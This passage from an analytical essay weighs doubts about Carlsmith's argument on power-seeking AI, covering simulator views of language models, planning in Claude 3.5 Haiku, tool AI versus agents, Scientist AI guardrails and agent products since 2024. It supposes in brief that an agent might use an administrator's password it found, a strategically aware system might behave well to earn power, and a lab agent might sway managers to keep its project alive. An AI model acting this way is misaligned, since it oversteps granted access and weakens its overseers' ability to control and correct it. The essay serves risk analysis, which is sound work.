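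It is also unclear how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles. They expect much longer post-training to create more opportunity for goals that don't belong to any character. Yet they report that their model of AI assistants' behaviour did not become less accurate during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training. This is their intuitive impression, not a measurement, and much of their evidence comes from their own company's models. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says it is less confident about whether post-training gives AIs goals beyond producing plausible text, and about whether the simulator view will remain a good model as post-training grows.

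### Planning inside the network

Some sceptics go further and doubt that a network that produces one token at a time can plan at all. But even ordinary prediction is more accurate when the network looks ahead. To choose "an" over "a" before "astronomer", the model must already represent something about the next word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case, found by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and it then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the researchers suppressed the representation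 of "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

The interference makes this better evidence than a probe alone would be, because it shows the model used the representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. The result refutes the claim that language models never plan beyond the next token. But the plan covers a single line, and the researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

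The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance leaves the simulator view largely intact. Human poets do the same, so a model that predicts poetry well will probably learn to do it too. One can accept that the network plans and still hold that it does so as part of simulating a character. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it learned to plan from prediction or from later rewards. The simulator view would be harder to defend if a goal inside the network stayed the same when the prompt called for a different character.

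### Shallow or unstable characters

Sceptics who give up the claim that the model has no goals can still argue that its characters are too unstable to be dangerous. The fullest defence of this second claim is *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), which identifies four problems with the underlying model. The model keeps no record from one call to the next, so a program must feed its history back to it. It can give different answers to the same question. Small changes of wording can alter its behaviour a great deal. It also deals with the world only through descriptions made of tokens, which may leave something out.

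Perrier and Bennett argue that it is hard to say where an agent built on a language model begins and ends, or whether it will be the same agent tomorrow. Two agents may share a model but use different notes, and one agent may switch between several sets of notes. A person, by contrast, remains the same person however one describes them. Memory, tools and planning modules help, but in their view cannot remove the problem, because these too work by putting text into the model.

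Unlike the simulator argument, this one does not depend on who owns the goals, so it would apply even if the whole system were plainly trying to do something. Its weakness is that a system can plan without the kind of identity Perrier and Bennett have in mind. If a person with severe amnesia faithfully follows a notebook, we can predict their actions from the goals written in it. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often the system departs from its notes. Perrier and Bennett accept that the practical effect of these problems is largely an empirical question, but they offer no measurements of their own.

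The characters do have flaws. Marks and colleagues show Claude Haiku 4.5 confirming in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, then telling the user that this is incorrect, before correcting itself. They suspect the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to apparent trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. But they also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. By default, the trained models sit at one extreme of this direction, near helpful human professionals, which suggests a fairly stable character. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the models away from that extreme.

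Instability makes long plans, including plans to gain power, less likely to succeed. It also makes good behaviour less dependable, because the same drift that interrupts a dangerous plan can make a careful assistant careless.

### The claim that no algorithm can be an agent

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that only living things are proper agents, a much stronger claim that excludes every computer program. A cell continually produces its own parts, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive. Its "software" (the genetic code) and its "hardware" (the proteins that read the code) make each other, while engineers keep the two apart in computers. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are ill-defined and they must work out what is relevant. An algorithm has only a small world of well-defined data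 and a target that somebody else supplied.

Jaeger may be right about natural agency, but most of his argument has little bearing on risk. He grants that algorithms can have purposes, some autonomy and models of the physical world, and that they already beat humans at complicated planning tasks. Carlsmith's definition requires no more than this. It also doesn't matter that a system's goals come from outside, since the players in the hide-and-seek experiment got their goal from OpenAI's researchers and still learned to take control of the ramps.

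Part of Jaeger's argument does matter, because he predicts what AI will be able to do. He holds that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguous, ill-defined problems and will rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. If that were true, an AI system could not run a company or outmanoeuvre a government, whatever we called it. But this prediction does not follow from the biology alone. A program does not need to produce its own parts to ask a customer what a vague request means, or to try several interpretations and see which works. We can find out how well such systems do this by observing them at work.

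### A week of software work

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to move its billing software to a new database within a week. The job takes 500 steps, and the agent keeps notes because the model cannot take in the whole history at once. On the third day, the agent fails to connect to the new database because it lacks permission.

On the simulator reading, the model is continuing the record of a competent engineer's week. The notes contain the goal and the next task, so the most plausible continuation is whatever such an engineer would do next, perhaps asking an administrator for access. The model has no stake in the deadline. If someone changed the goal in the notes overnight to keeping the old database, the model would continue the record of an engineer doing that.

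On the agent reading, the planner is the whole system, including the model, the notes and the tools. It represents the state of the software, compares ways of reaching the target and looks for another when one fails. It is still a planner if most of its plan is stored in a text file, just as an architect is still a planner if the plans are kept in a drawer.

Both readings predict that the agent will try to get past the missing permission, so success by Friday would not show which is right. They differ more on what it will do if it finds an administrator's password in an old file. If the model is imitating a conscientious engineer, it will leave the password alone or ask first. If training rewarded it whenever the tests passed, without checking how, it may have learned to use any access that works, even while its notes describe a careful engineer. If the notes were changed to tell the agent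 to stop and it still tried to make the tests pass, its goal would not simply be part of the current text.

Instability is a more serious worry the longer the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing sight of its goal. The chance that it is still pursuing that goal after 500 steps is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%. If tests and reminders catch nine lapses out of ten, the chance of a lasting lapse falls to 0.1% per step, and the agent keeps its goal for all 500 steps about 61% of the time. Perrier and Bennett expect such additions only to reduce the problem, not to cure it, but a reduction can still turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

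### Which of Carlsmith's premises each version would lower

The doubts in this family bear on different premises.

| If this is true | Premise it lowers |
|---|---|
| Systems that rely on language models cannot hold a goal through long tasks, and no affordable method fixes this or replaces them. | Timelines (premise 1) |
| No algorithm can handle ill-defined problems. | Timelines, because advanced capability would be out of reach |
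| Simulated characters can do nearly all valuable work without strategically aware planning. | Incentives (premise 2) |
| Models have no goals of their own, and developers can reliably choose the goals of the characters. | Difficulty of alignment (premise 3) |

The pure simulator view, on which goals belong only to the simulated characters, does not by itself make either of the first two premises less likely. A sufficiently capable character that plans with a good understanding of power and acts through tools is close enough to an APS system. The incentives premise becomes less likely only if simulation makes such planning unnecessary, and Andreas points out that people want agents for many applications. If rewarding outcomes is the cheapest way to get reliable AI software engineers, and it produces planners as a side effect, the incentives premise becomes more likely, given how broadly Carlsmith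 uses "incentives".

The simulator view bears most directly on the third premise, that it is much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do. Marks and colleagues note that if understanding the Assistant were enough to predict the whole system, developers would only have to make sure that this one character had safe intentions. They could study its traits with familiar concepts and add good examples to the training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and more descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. A reader persuaded by this has reason to lower Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise, but not to change the credences for the first two. The insecure-code experiments are a reason not to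 lower it far, because the developers of a real system might not notice that a narrow part of its training had selected a character who wants power.

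## The argument that tools and specialised services would be enough

A sceptic can accept that companies could build APS systems but doubt that they would have much reason to. If AI supplied predictions, designs and plans, and people made the decisions, people might get most of what they want from AI without any system that pursues objectives. This doubt concerns Carlsmith's incentives premise.

People in this debate often treat three claims as one: that highly capable AI without agency is possible, that it would be competitive with agents, and that people would choose it. None of these guarantees the next. A non-agentic design may work but cost far too much to compete. Even if it is competitive, buyers may prefer agents because they want to hand over the whole job. The law may also require non-agentic systems where they are uncompetitive, so that they are adopted anyway.

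### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the classic version of this argument in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on how to build "friendly" AI agents. A forum user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's model for a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

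Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A. He thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software, and wherever they can, they can leave the execution out. The program then does most of the planning, and a person acts. Nothing instructs the program to bring about a high value of P, so power-seeking should not arise and the program has no reason to trick the user.

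In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, called such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Such systems would still plan, as the term indicates. He had argued earlier that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it must decide what information to gather and how to think about it. Karnofsky found this vague, and replied that modern software already optimises powerfully while running as a tool. That is a good answer for software that programmers write by hand, but in a trained neural network nobody writes the calculating and the executing as separate steps. Karnofsky admitted he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into these steps.

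Other critics told him that a tool must collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed, or make only a few simple and safe queries and recommend any further collection to its users. Over time, people could let it skip those steps of human review that had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

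A faster way to get an agent is to write a short program that asks the tool which action would best advance a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the data and asks again. This loop supplies the step that Karnofsky left out. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool may propose this step. If someone asks for the best plan within their resources, the tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can refuse. A loop also does not make a good agent out of unreliable answers. Auto-GPT, a program released in 2023, put GPT-4 in such a loop and often got stuck repeating the same steps. The loop shows that building only tools does little to prevent agents, because anyone with access to a capable tool can turn it into one, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to.

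### Branwen's case that tools lose at acting and at learning

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that the writer Gwern Branwen has since extended, argues that economic and technical pressure makes it necessary for tool AIs to become agents.

Part of the pressure to build agents rather than tools comes from the speed gained by letting an AI act without human approval. If approval takes up a share h of the time a decision needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast, so requiring approval sacrifices more speed as the AI improves. Branwen's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Even a perfect program could then at most double the firm's speed, while a rival without an overseer would not face this limit.

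Human approval can also make decisions worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and their choices still helped them win. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

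Branwen thinks the pressure from learning is more important, because a system that chooses what to look at learns faster than one that takes whatever data it gets. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 100 mg, and we want to find that dose to within 1 mg. Testing a fixed series of doses takes about 100 tests. Testing 50 mg first, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and halving the range each time takes seven. In simple problems like this, choosing each test based on earlier results makes the number of tests needed for an error of ε proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

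A system can also create data that nobody would have collected for it. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games of Go, and Branwen credits its later self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level. A robot arm that moved at random might never grip anything, so a tool trained on a record of its movements would have no successes to learn from. Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough data can match any tool and sometimes beat it, since the agent can learn when acting doesn't help and restrict itself to answering questions in those cases.

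The argument from learning is a weaker case for APS systems than it looks. A program that halves the range of doses chooses its own tests, but it has no model of people or power, and nobody would consider it dangerous. Most of Branwen's examples are similar, with a network choosing which part of an image to study, how long to compute or which examples to train on. They show that small decisions improve learning, and therefore that planning in a loose sense is useful. Language models have also learned a great deal from fixed text that they did not choose. Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. So a system could get most of its knowledge from prediction, with only a little decision-making added.

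The argument from acting is harder to answer, but it is much stronger in some industries than in others. Chess and trading reward speed and give a clear result within minutes. In medicine or law, the result comes late and someone is held responsible for errors. Branwen's trading example illustrates both the pressure to remove people from decisions and the danger of doing so. He thinks firms cannot keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, and that this helps explain the disaster at Knight Capital, whose trading software lost heavily before anyone could stop it. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

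### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task and together form an economy with no central agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe.

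One of the services is developing new services. When a customer needs something that no existing service can do, AI systems for research and development build one that can, so the collection is as general as any single mind could be. AI can also speed up its own progress through many systems that do research, without any agent rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler said that agents are "not central" to this picture, but are products useful for particular services.

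Some services plan, for instance by proposing designs or dividing a large task into smaller ones, but they act within their tasks, and people set the goals and make the strategic decisions. Drexler gives several reasons why power-seeking should not arise. A service with a bounded task and a fixed budget gains little from extra power. A system made of many services need not behave like a single agent with a single objective. The services can also compete and check each other's work, and he considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt.

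Drexler also responds to the worry that an adviser will manipulate its clients. Suppose a medical system estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of recovery with surgery and 65% with drugs. It can report both figures. A system that instead chose its words to maximise the patient's chance of recovery would have a reason to exaggerate the side effects of the drugs, because a frightened patient is more likely to have the surgery. Both systems optimise for good results, but only the second gains by influencing the decision. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour advice that people find too appealing.

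He argues that people can guide and monitor AI research without slowing it down, because they don't have to approve every experiment. He also argues that competition provides little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. This second claim is plausible where decisions are slow, since a firm that takes a week to decide whether to enter a new market loses little by leaving the decision to its directors. It is less plausible in a war, or in any market where rivals' AI systems change prices and products by the hour.

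Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. These arguments do not apply to an agent that runs a factory for a year, which has a bounded goal but may still understand the effects of gaining power. People and institutions have long-term aims, and Carlsmith expects competition to push them to automate more and more of the work of pursuing those aims, even though systems with short-term goals could do many of the tasks involved.

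Drexler also doesn't predict a world without dangerous agents. His report says that comprehensive services could make such agents easier to build, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among interacting services need further study. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later remark that the importance of agent-focused concerns "is assumed, not debated". His view therefore gives more reason to expect good defences when dangerous agents arrive than to expect that they won't arrive. That would lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's later premises, on damage and loss of control, more than the probability of his premise on incentives.

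### Specialisation and the modularity dispute

Ben Garfinkel, the governance researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, supplied many of its doubts about agency. One doubt is that specialised systems often work better than general ones. A phone's torch and camera are worse than the best torches and cameras, because the phone has to be both. An AI system that does one job may need little planning and no understanding of power. Developers can also tailor AI systems to particular tasks much more freely than they can tailor people.

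Carlsmith replies that people still use general-purpose devices such as phones. One general system can be cheaper to build and store than ten specialised ones. It can adapt when a factory changes its product, and a single assistant saves the trouble of coordinating separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Many valuable jobs, such as designing railway systems, also offer too few examples to train a specialist. The cheapest approach may be to train a general system that learns new tasks quickly, then specialise it. Specialised systems can also be dangerous, for example if they are built to hack into computers and copy themselves.

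Specialised systems may also form a planner when combined, as the example of the fully automated company showed. In Carlsmith's version, a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, a second generates plans that should score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The company deliberately designed these systems to plan together.

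In his Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel says he would bet that automated engineering will stay modular to a significant degree. He points out that science and engineering already depend on large networks of people and machines. For example, thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station. He is more optimistic about a world in which any problems come from how people connected the parts.

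Carlsmith shares some of this optimism but doubts that modularity helps by itself. If engineers need machine learning for the basic tasks, most of the useful thinking may happen inside the modules, where nobody can follow it. The automated company would then be hard to understand in the ways that both institutions and neural networks are. Modularity helps if the connections between modules let people see what is happening and stop it. A human who replaced the company's legal and ethical module and could veto plans would be a real check, but one who only copied figures from one module to the next would not change how the system behaved.

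Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagree about whether any task requires planning. Garfinkel generalises from his chess program that learns to protect its queen without planning. With enough experience, he argues, a system could learn to do anything a planner can, so planning has no special usefulness. But experience is often scarce, and he accepts that planning is then a much more efficient way to get good results. Carlsmith thinks some tasks do require planning. His deliberately extreme example is landing on a new planet and building a working car from unfamiliar materials before time runs out, with no record of earlier attempts to learn from.

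Carlsmith warns, against his own side of the argument, that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI will need Y" have a poor record. Early systems did a good deal of complex coding and driving without clearly having the high-level planning or broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected those tasks to require. The warning weakens any argument that science or management must require strategic awareness because scientists and managers have it. It has less effect on Branwen's case, which rests on the problems caused by human delay and error and does not depend on how the AI thinks.

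Garfinkel wrote that if models performed dramatically better when they had more time to think, this would be one kind of evidence that networks learn to plan without anyone intending it. Reasoning models released since 2024 do so on many problems in mathematics and programming. Longer reasoning is not always planning, but by Garfinkel's test the case for emergent planning is stronger than when he wrote.

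### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should remain in control of. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, the AI systems they describe may plan and act. They stress the difference between capability and power, since a very capable system can still have only the access and authority that people have given it. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

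On this view, dangerous power-seeking should not arise, because organisations hand over power slowly. A system must work reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. One that took instructions too literally, or took resources it had not been given, would fail long before it could do great harm.

This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but it is much weaker for a strategically aware one, which could work out that behaving well in minor roles is the way to get major ones. Their answer to the problem of slow human approval is more convincing. Supervision can consist of limits on what a system may access, automatic cut-offs when something unusual happens, and audits afterwards, without a human approving each action. Employers control staff in much the same way without reading every email. Branwen would reply that such supervision weakens over time.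 He cites indications that operational pressure was leading the human overseers of American military drones to approve decisions without properly checking them.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about how soon such systems will come and how fast they will spread. The normal-technology view therefore casts only modest doubt on whether agentic AI will be built. It gives a reason to expect autonomy to grow gradually and under supervision, which bears mainly on Carlsmith's premises about deployment and correction.

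### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose building AI that deliberately lacks agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness, and aims to keep the intelligence while restricting the other two. The proposed "Scientist AI" has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with probabilities, so if two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that a drug is safe, the system should report that the drug's safety is uncertain rather than assume that either theory is right.

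Any planning the system does is about how to find good explanations, and people take the actions. Developers would train it to explain what it observes, without rewarding it for pleasing users or changing the world, so it should not develop power-seeking behaviour. Forecasts can be risky because publishing a prediction of a bank run might start one, and a system that gained from being right could have a reason to make its predictions come true. The design tries to prevent this by having the system answer as if its answer would have no effect.

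Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.1%, it would block an action that it estimated had a 2% chance of causing serious harm.

The loop that undermines Karnofsky's tool is also a problem for this design. A system that can accurately estimate the results of any action has most of what an agent needs, and someone else can supply the goal. A good enough model of the world will also include how people deceive each other and gain power. A system can have this knowledge without using it, but the knowledge makes misuse easier.

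The 2025 paper is a research plan, and in June of that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to carry it out. He proposed the design because he saw companies rushing to build agents, so the proposal isn't evidence that the market would choose non-agentic AI on its own. Using the design as a guardrail only makes sense if agents are built. If Scientist AI works, it will do more to make APS systems safer than to make them unnecessary, unless governments or developers decide to use it instead.

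### Drug discovery with a tool and with an agent

Branwen describes how a tool might be used to discover drugs. Developers train a model on a large set of chemical structures, each labelled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug. The model classifies new structures, and doctors run the trials and decide what to give their patients. We can add some detail, with invented numbers, to see where planning enters.

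In the tool workflow, chemists choose a protein for the drug to act on. The model scores a million compounds, and the chemists pick fifty to make and test. They look at the results, decide what went wrong, retrain the model and begin again. Each round takes ten days of testing and four days of decisions by the chemists. The chemists do all the planning about the outside world in those four days, so the model doesn't need any representation of the laboratory.

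In the agent workflow, the company gives a language-model agent the same protein, a budget and a limit on toxicity. The agent picks the fifty compounds, orders them from an automated laboratory, reads the results and chooses the next fifty. Because it plans across rounds, it may spend money on a test that looks uninformative but will rule out a whole family of compounds later. This planning requires only a model of chemistry and a budget, and a fairly simple statistical program could do some of it. The agent shows strategic awareness when it deals with people, for example by noticing that a disappointing report may lead managers to cancel the project and that another source of money would keep it going. A company might not want its laboratory software to understand such things, but an agent built on a general language model probably would already.

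In 140 days, the chemists complete ten rounds and the agent completes fourteen, which is a useful but not decisive advantage. If better robots cut testing to one day, the chemists complete 28 rounds and the agent completes 140. Human approval has gone from a small share of the chemists' time per round to most of it, although the people work as fast as before.

An agent's speed matters less once clinical trials are counted. If the trials take six years, even the 112 days that the chemists spend on decisions over 28 rounds add only about 5% to their length, and few companies would risk a scandal to save that time. The trials involve patients, doctors and regulators, so an agent can't speed them up by thinking faster. Agents would have their largest advantage in early research and in design work done entirely on computers. As a compromise, the company could let the agent run freely within a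 fixed list of safe reactions and a weekly budget, and have chemists review its direction every month. This keeps nearly all the speed, but it means using an agent and limiting its power, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### What would show that non-agentic AI is possible, competitive or chosen

To show that non-agentic AI is possible at the level that matters, someone would have to build a system that beats the best people at something like scientific research and shows no sign, in its behaviour or internal workings, of planning towards objectives. Translation and protein classification do not settle this. Carlsmith grants that they need no agentic planning at present levels of performance, but he leaves open what methods will emerge as developers push performance much higher. The language model that chose its rhymes in advance is a small example of planning that one would not expect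 from a simple description of the task.

Testing whether tools can compete with autonomous agents would require trials in which people using tools and agents working alone do the same work. A fair comparison would include the cost of human review for the tools and the cost of rare, expensive failures for the agents. Researchers would have to repeat the trials as the models improved, because a human contribution can be valuable for years and then become a liability, as it did in advanced chess.

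Whether people will choose non-agentic AI depends on laws, habits and fears as well as on performance. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are making AI agentic because it is good business and users want it. Karnofsky had already considered the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He did not deny it, but concluded that the remedy was security against reckless developers. One reader of the reposted objection thought people would inevitably build whatever they could. Another answered that nobody is known to have built a cobalt bomb, then conceded that bombs need huge facilities and political will, whereas an agent may need only knowledge and a powerful enough computer. Carlsmith mentions two further motives for restraint: the danger of APS systems and the possibility that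 they deserve moral concern. He expects different actors to weigh these motives very differently.

Of the three claims, the one about competitiveness bears most directly on the incentives premise. Anyone who thinks that people with good tools will keep pace with agents in research, business and war has a strong reason to lower Carlsmith's 80%. Carlsmith agrees, writing that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems are not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. Being persuaded by Bengio that Scientist AI is possible is not, by itself, a reason to lower the estimate.

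## Commercial incentives to build autonomous agents

Companies choose between building tools and agents based on what they expect to sell, what they know how to train and what they fear may go wrong. They can do this without settling whether tools could match agents. Their choices since 2024 are evidence about the incentives premise, although they are better evidence about planning than about strategic awareness.

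### Three sources of pressure

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect pressure towards APS systems, and he gives most weight to the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. Planning is a general way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar environment with little room for trial and error. Many tasks fit this description, including selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war, as well as smaller jobs within them, such as gathering information or managing a budget. Strategic awareness is close to an ordinary understanding of the situation, including who else is involved and which routes to the goal are open. Even a system that only makes predictions may do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

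Another reason to build planners is that they may be the cheapest systems to train. As Carlsmith says in reply to Garfinkel, many jobs offer too few examples to train a specialist. Developers might instead create systems that learn new tasks quickly by letting many agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, then adapting them to particular jobs. These agents would already be able to plan and have a broad picture of the world, whether or not their jobs required it. Carlsmith adds that a system trained on huge collections of internet text seems unlikely to remain ignorant of its strategic situation.

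Planning and strategic awareness may also appear as by-products of training. A network trained hard enough to predict text might begin to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might be unable to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts that nobody meant to give it. For example, a model given only a company's invoices might infer which security software the company runs. Carlsmith notes that the more useful planning is, the more often training will produce it without anyone intending it.

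All three count as "incentives" in Carlsmith's broad sense, in which people have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is cheap. A company that wants software to book flights may have no use for strategic awareness, and may prefer software without it. But if the cheapest good booking agent runs on a strategically aware model, the company still has an incentive to use it.

This broad usage makes the premise easier to satisfy and harder to test. Poor sales of agents would be evidence that autonomy is less useful than it looks. They would be only weak evidence about whether agency arises as a by-product, because a product sold as a question-answering tool might still plan internally.

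### What would make an incentive strong

Carlsmith asks whether the relevant actors will have strong incentives to build autonomous agents, especially on a widespread scale. This excludes a lone enthusiast, but he sets no threshold for "strong". One could measure strength by how much more buyers gain from an agent than from the best alternative, how much work they hand over to it, or how large a loss developers will accept before they stop building agents.

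The gain to the buyer depends heavily on what mistakes cost. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that staff using a good tool do a job for $100 and never make a mistake. An agent does the job for $10 but sometimes fails. A human check costs $40 per job and catches nine failures in ten. The company's average cost per job with the agent is then:

without a check: $10 + failure rate × company's loss per failure

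with a check: $10 + $40 + 0.1 × failure rate × company's loss per failure

| Failure rate | Company's loss per failure | Agent without a check | Agent with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,000 | $70 | $56 |
| 0.5% | $3,000 | $25 | $51.50 |
| 0.5% | $30,000 | $160 | $65 |
| 2% | $300 (others bear $2,700) | $16 | $50.60 |

In the first row, the company uses the agent and keeps the human check. When the agent fails in only one of 200 jobs, the check costs more than it saves, so the company has a reason to drop it. If a failure costs $30,000, as it might in medicine or law, the check is again worth paying for, and an unsupervised agent is worse than no agent.

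In the last row, a failure still does $3,000 of damage, but the company pays only a tenth of it. So the company drops the check, even though the job's total cost to everyone is $70 without the check and $56 with it. Carlsmith has this kind of gap between private and total costs in mind when he compares deploying risky AI to emitting carbon, where emitters give little weight to the social costs.

Some version of the agent beats the $100 tool in every row, so a company that insists on human approval may still have a strong incentive to use agents. For the tool to beat every version of the agent, failures would have to cost the company more than $500 per job on average before any checking, for example if one job in twenty fails and each failure costs more than $10,000. Many jobs may be like that, particularly while agents are unreliable, but the sceptical argument requires most of the important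 ones to stay that way.

### The products launched since 2024

In 2021 Carlsmith counted existing AI systems as slight evidence against the premise that there will be strong incentives to build agentic, strategically aware AI. Those systems either did not plan or did not understand their strategic situation. He thought this was partly because nobody knew how to build systems that did both, but that it might also indicate which systems would matter economically.

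The products on sale have changed a great deal since then. When this change was beginning, Lazar (2024) judged in *Frontier AI Ethics* that language models could not yet plan and reason well enough to run agents that worked reliably without supervision where the stakes were high. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia were nevertheless working on agents that would at least act as assistants, while OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies were trying to build more autonomous ones. That these companies invested before agents were reliable shows that they expected demand, which is weaker evidence of a commercial incentive than customers paying for results.

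According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic introduced its first model for operating a computer in October 2024, and Google introduced a prototype of a "universal AI assistant" that December. OpenAI released Operator, which it presented as its first agent, on 23 January 2025. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. In late 2024, LinkedIn also introduced an AI assistant for recruiters, and the payments company Stripe published a way for agents to handle money. Kolt thinks the only question is when agents will become ubiquitous, but these launches alone don't establish that they will.

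*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful inventory of AI agents. It documents the 30 agents, out of 95 candidates, that met its criteria at the end of 2025. Each had to be able to pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle more than one narrow kind of task. Each also had to be publicly available and either widely searched for or made by a large or otherwise significant developer. Twenty-four of the 30 first appeared or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

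"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" grades autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work and makes the decisions. At level 2 the user collaborates with the agent, at level 3 the agent consults the user, at level 4 the user gives approval, and at level 5 the user only watches.

| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools, such as Claude Code | 12 | Levels 1–3, higher in some modes | Many wait for the next message; some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands. |
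| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | Levels 4–5 | Some ask only before logins and payments, and some can't easily be steered once they start. |
| Business platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, often 3–5 in use | Customers set the rules in advance, and an event such as a new email can start the agent. |

The AI Agent Index is good evidence that many large companies sell autonomous AI systems. It can't show what share of all AI use is autonomous, because it excludes systems without autonomy. According to its *Further Details*, autonomy levels are rising as more agents are released, but the levels it cites as evidence compare types of product and don't show change over time.

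The index also does not measure how much autonomy people actually grant. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and did not observe customers. A product that can run at level 5 may spend most of its time waiting for approval. HubSpot's agents for business customers, for example, need approval for actions by default, but customers can let agents that start automatically run in the background without it. Measuring the demand for autonomy would require data on how many customers change that setting and whether they change it back after something goes wrong.

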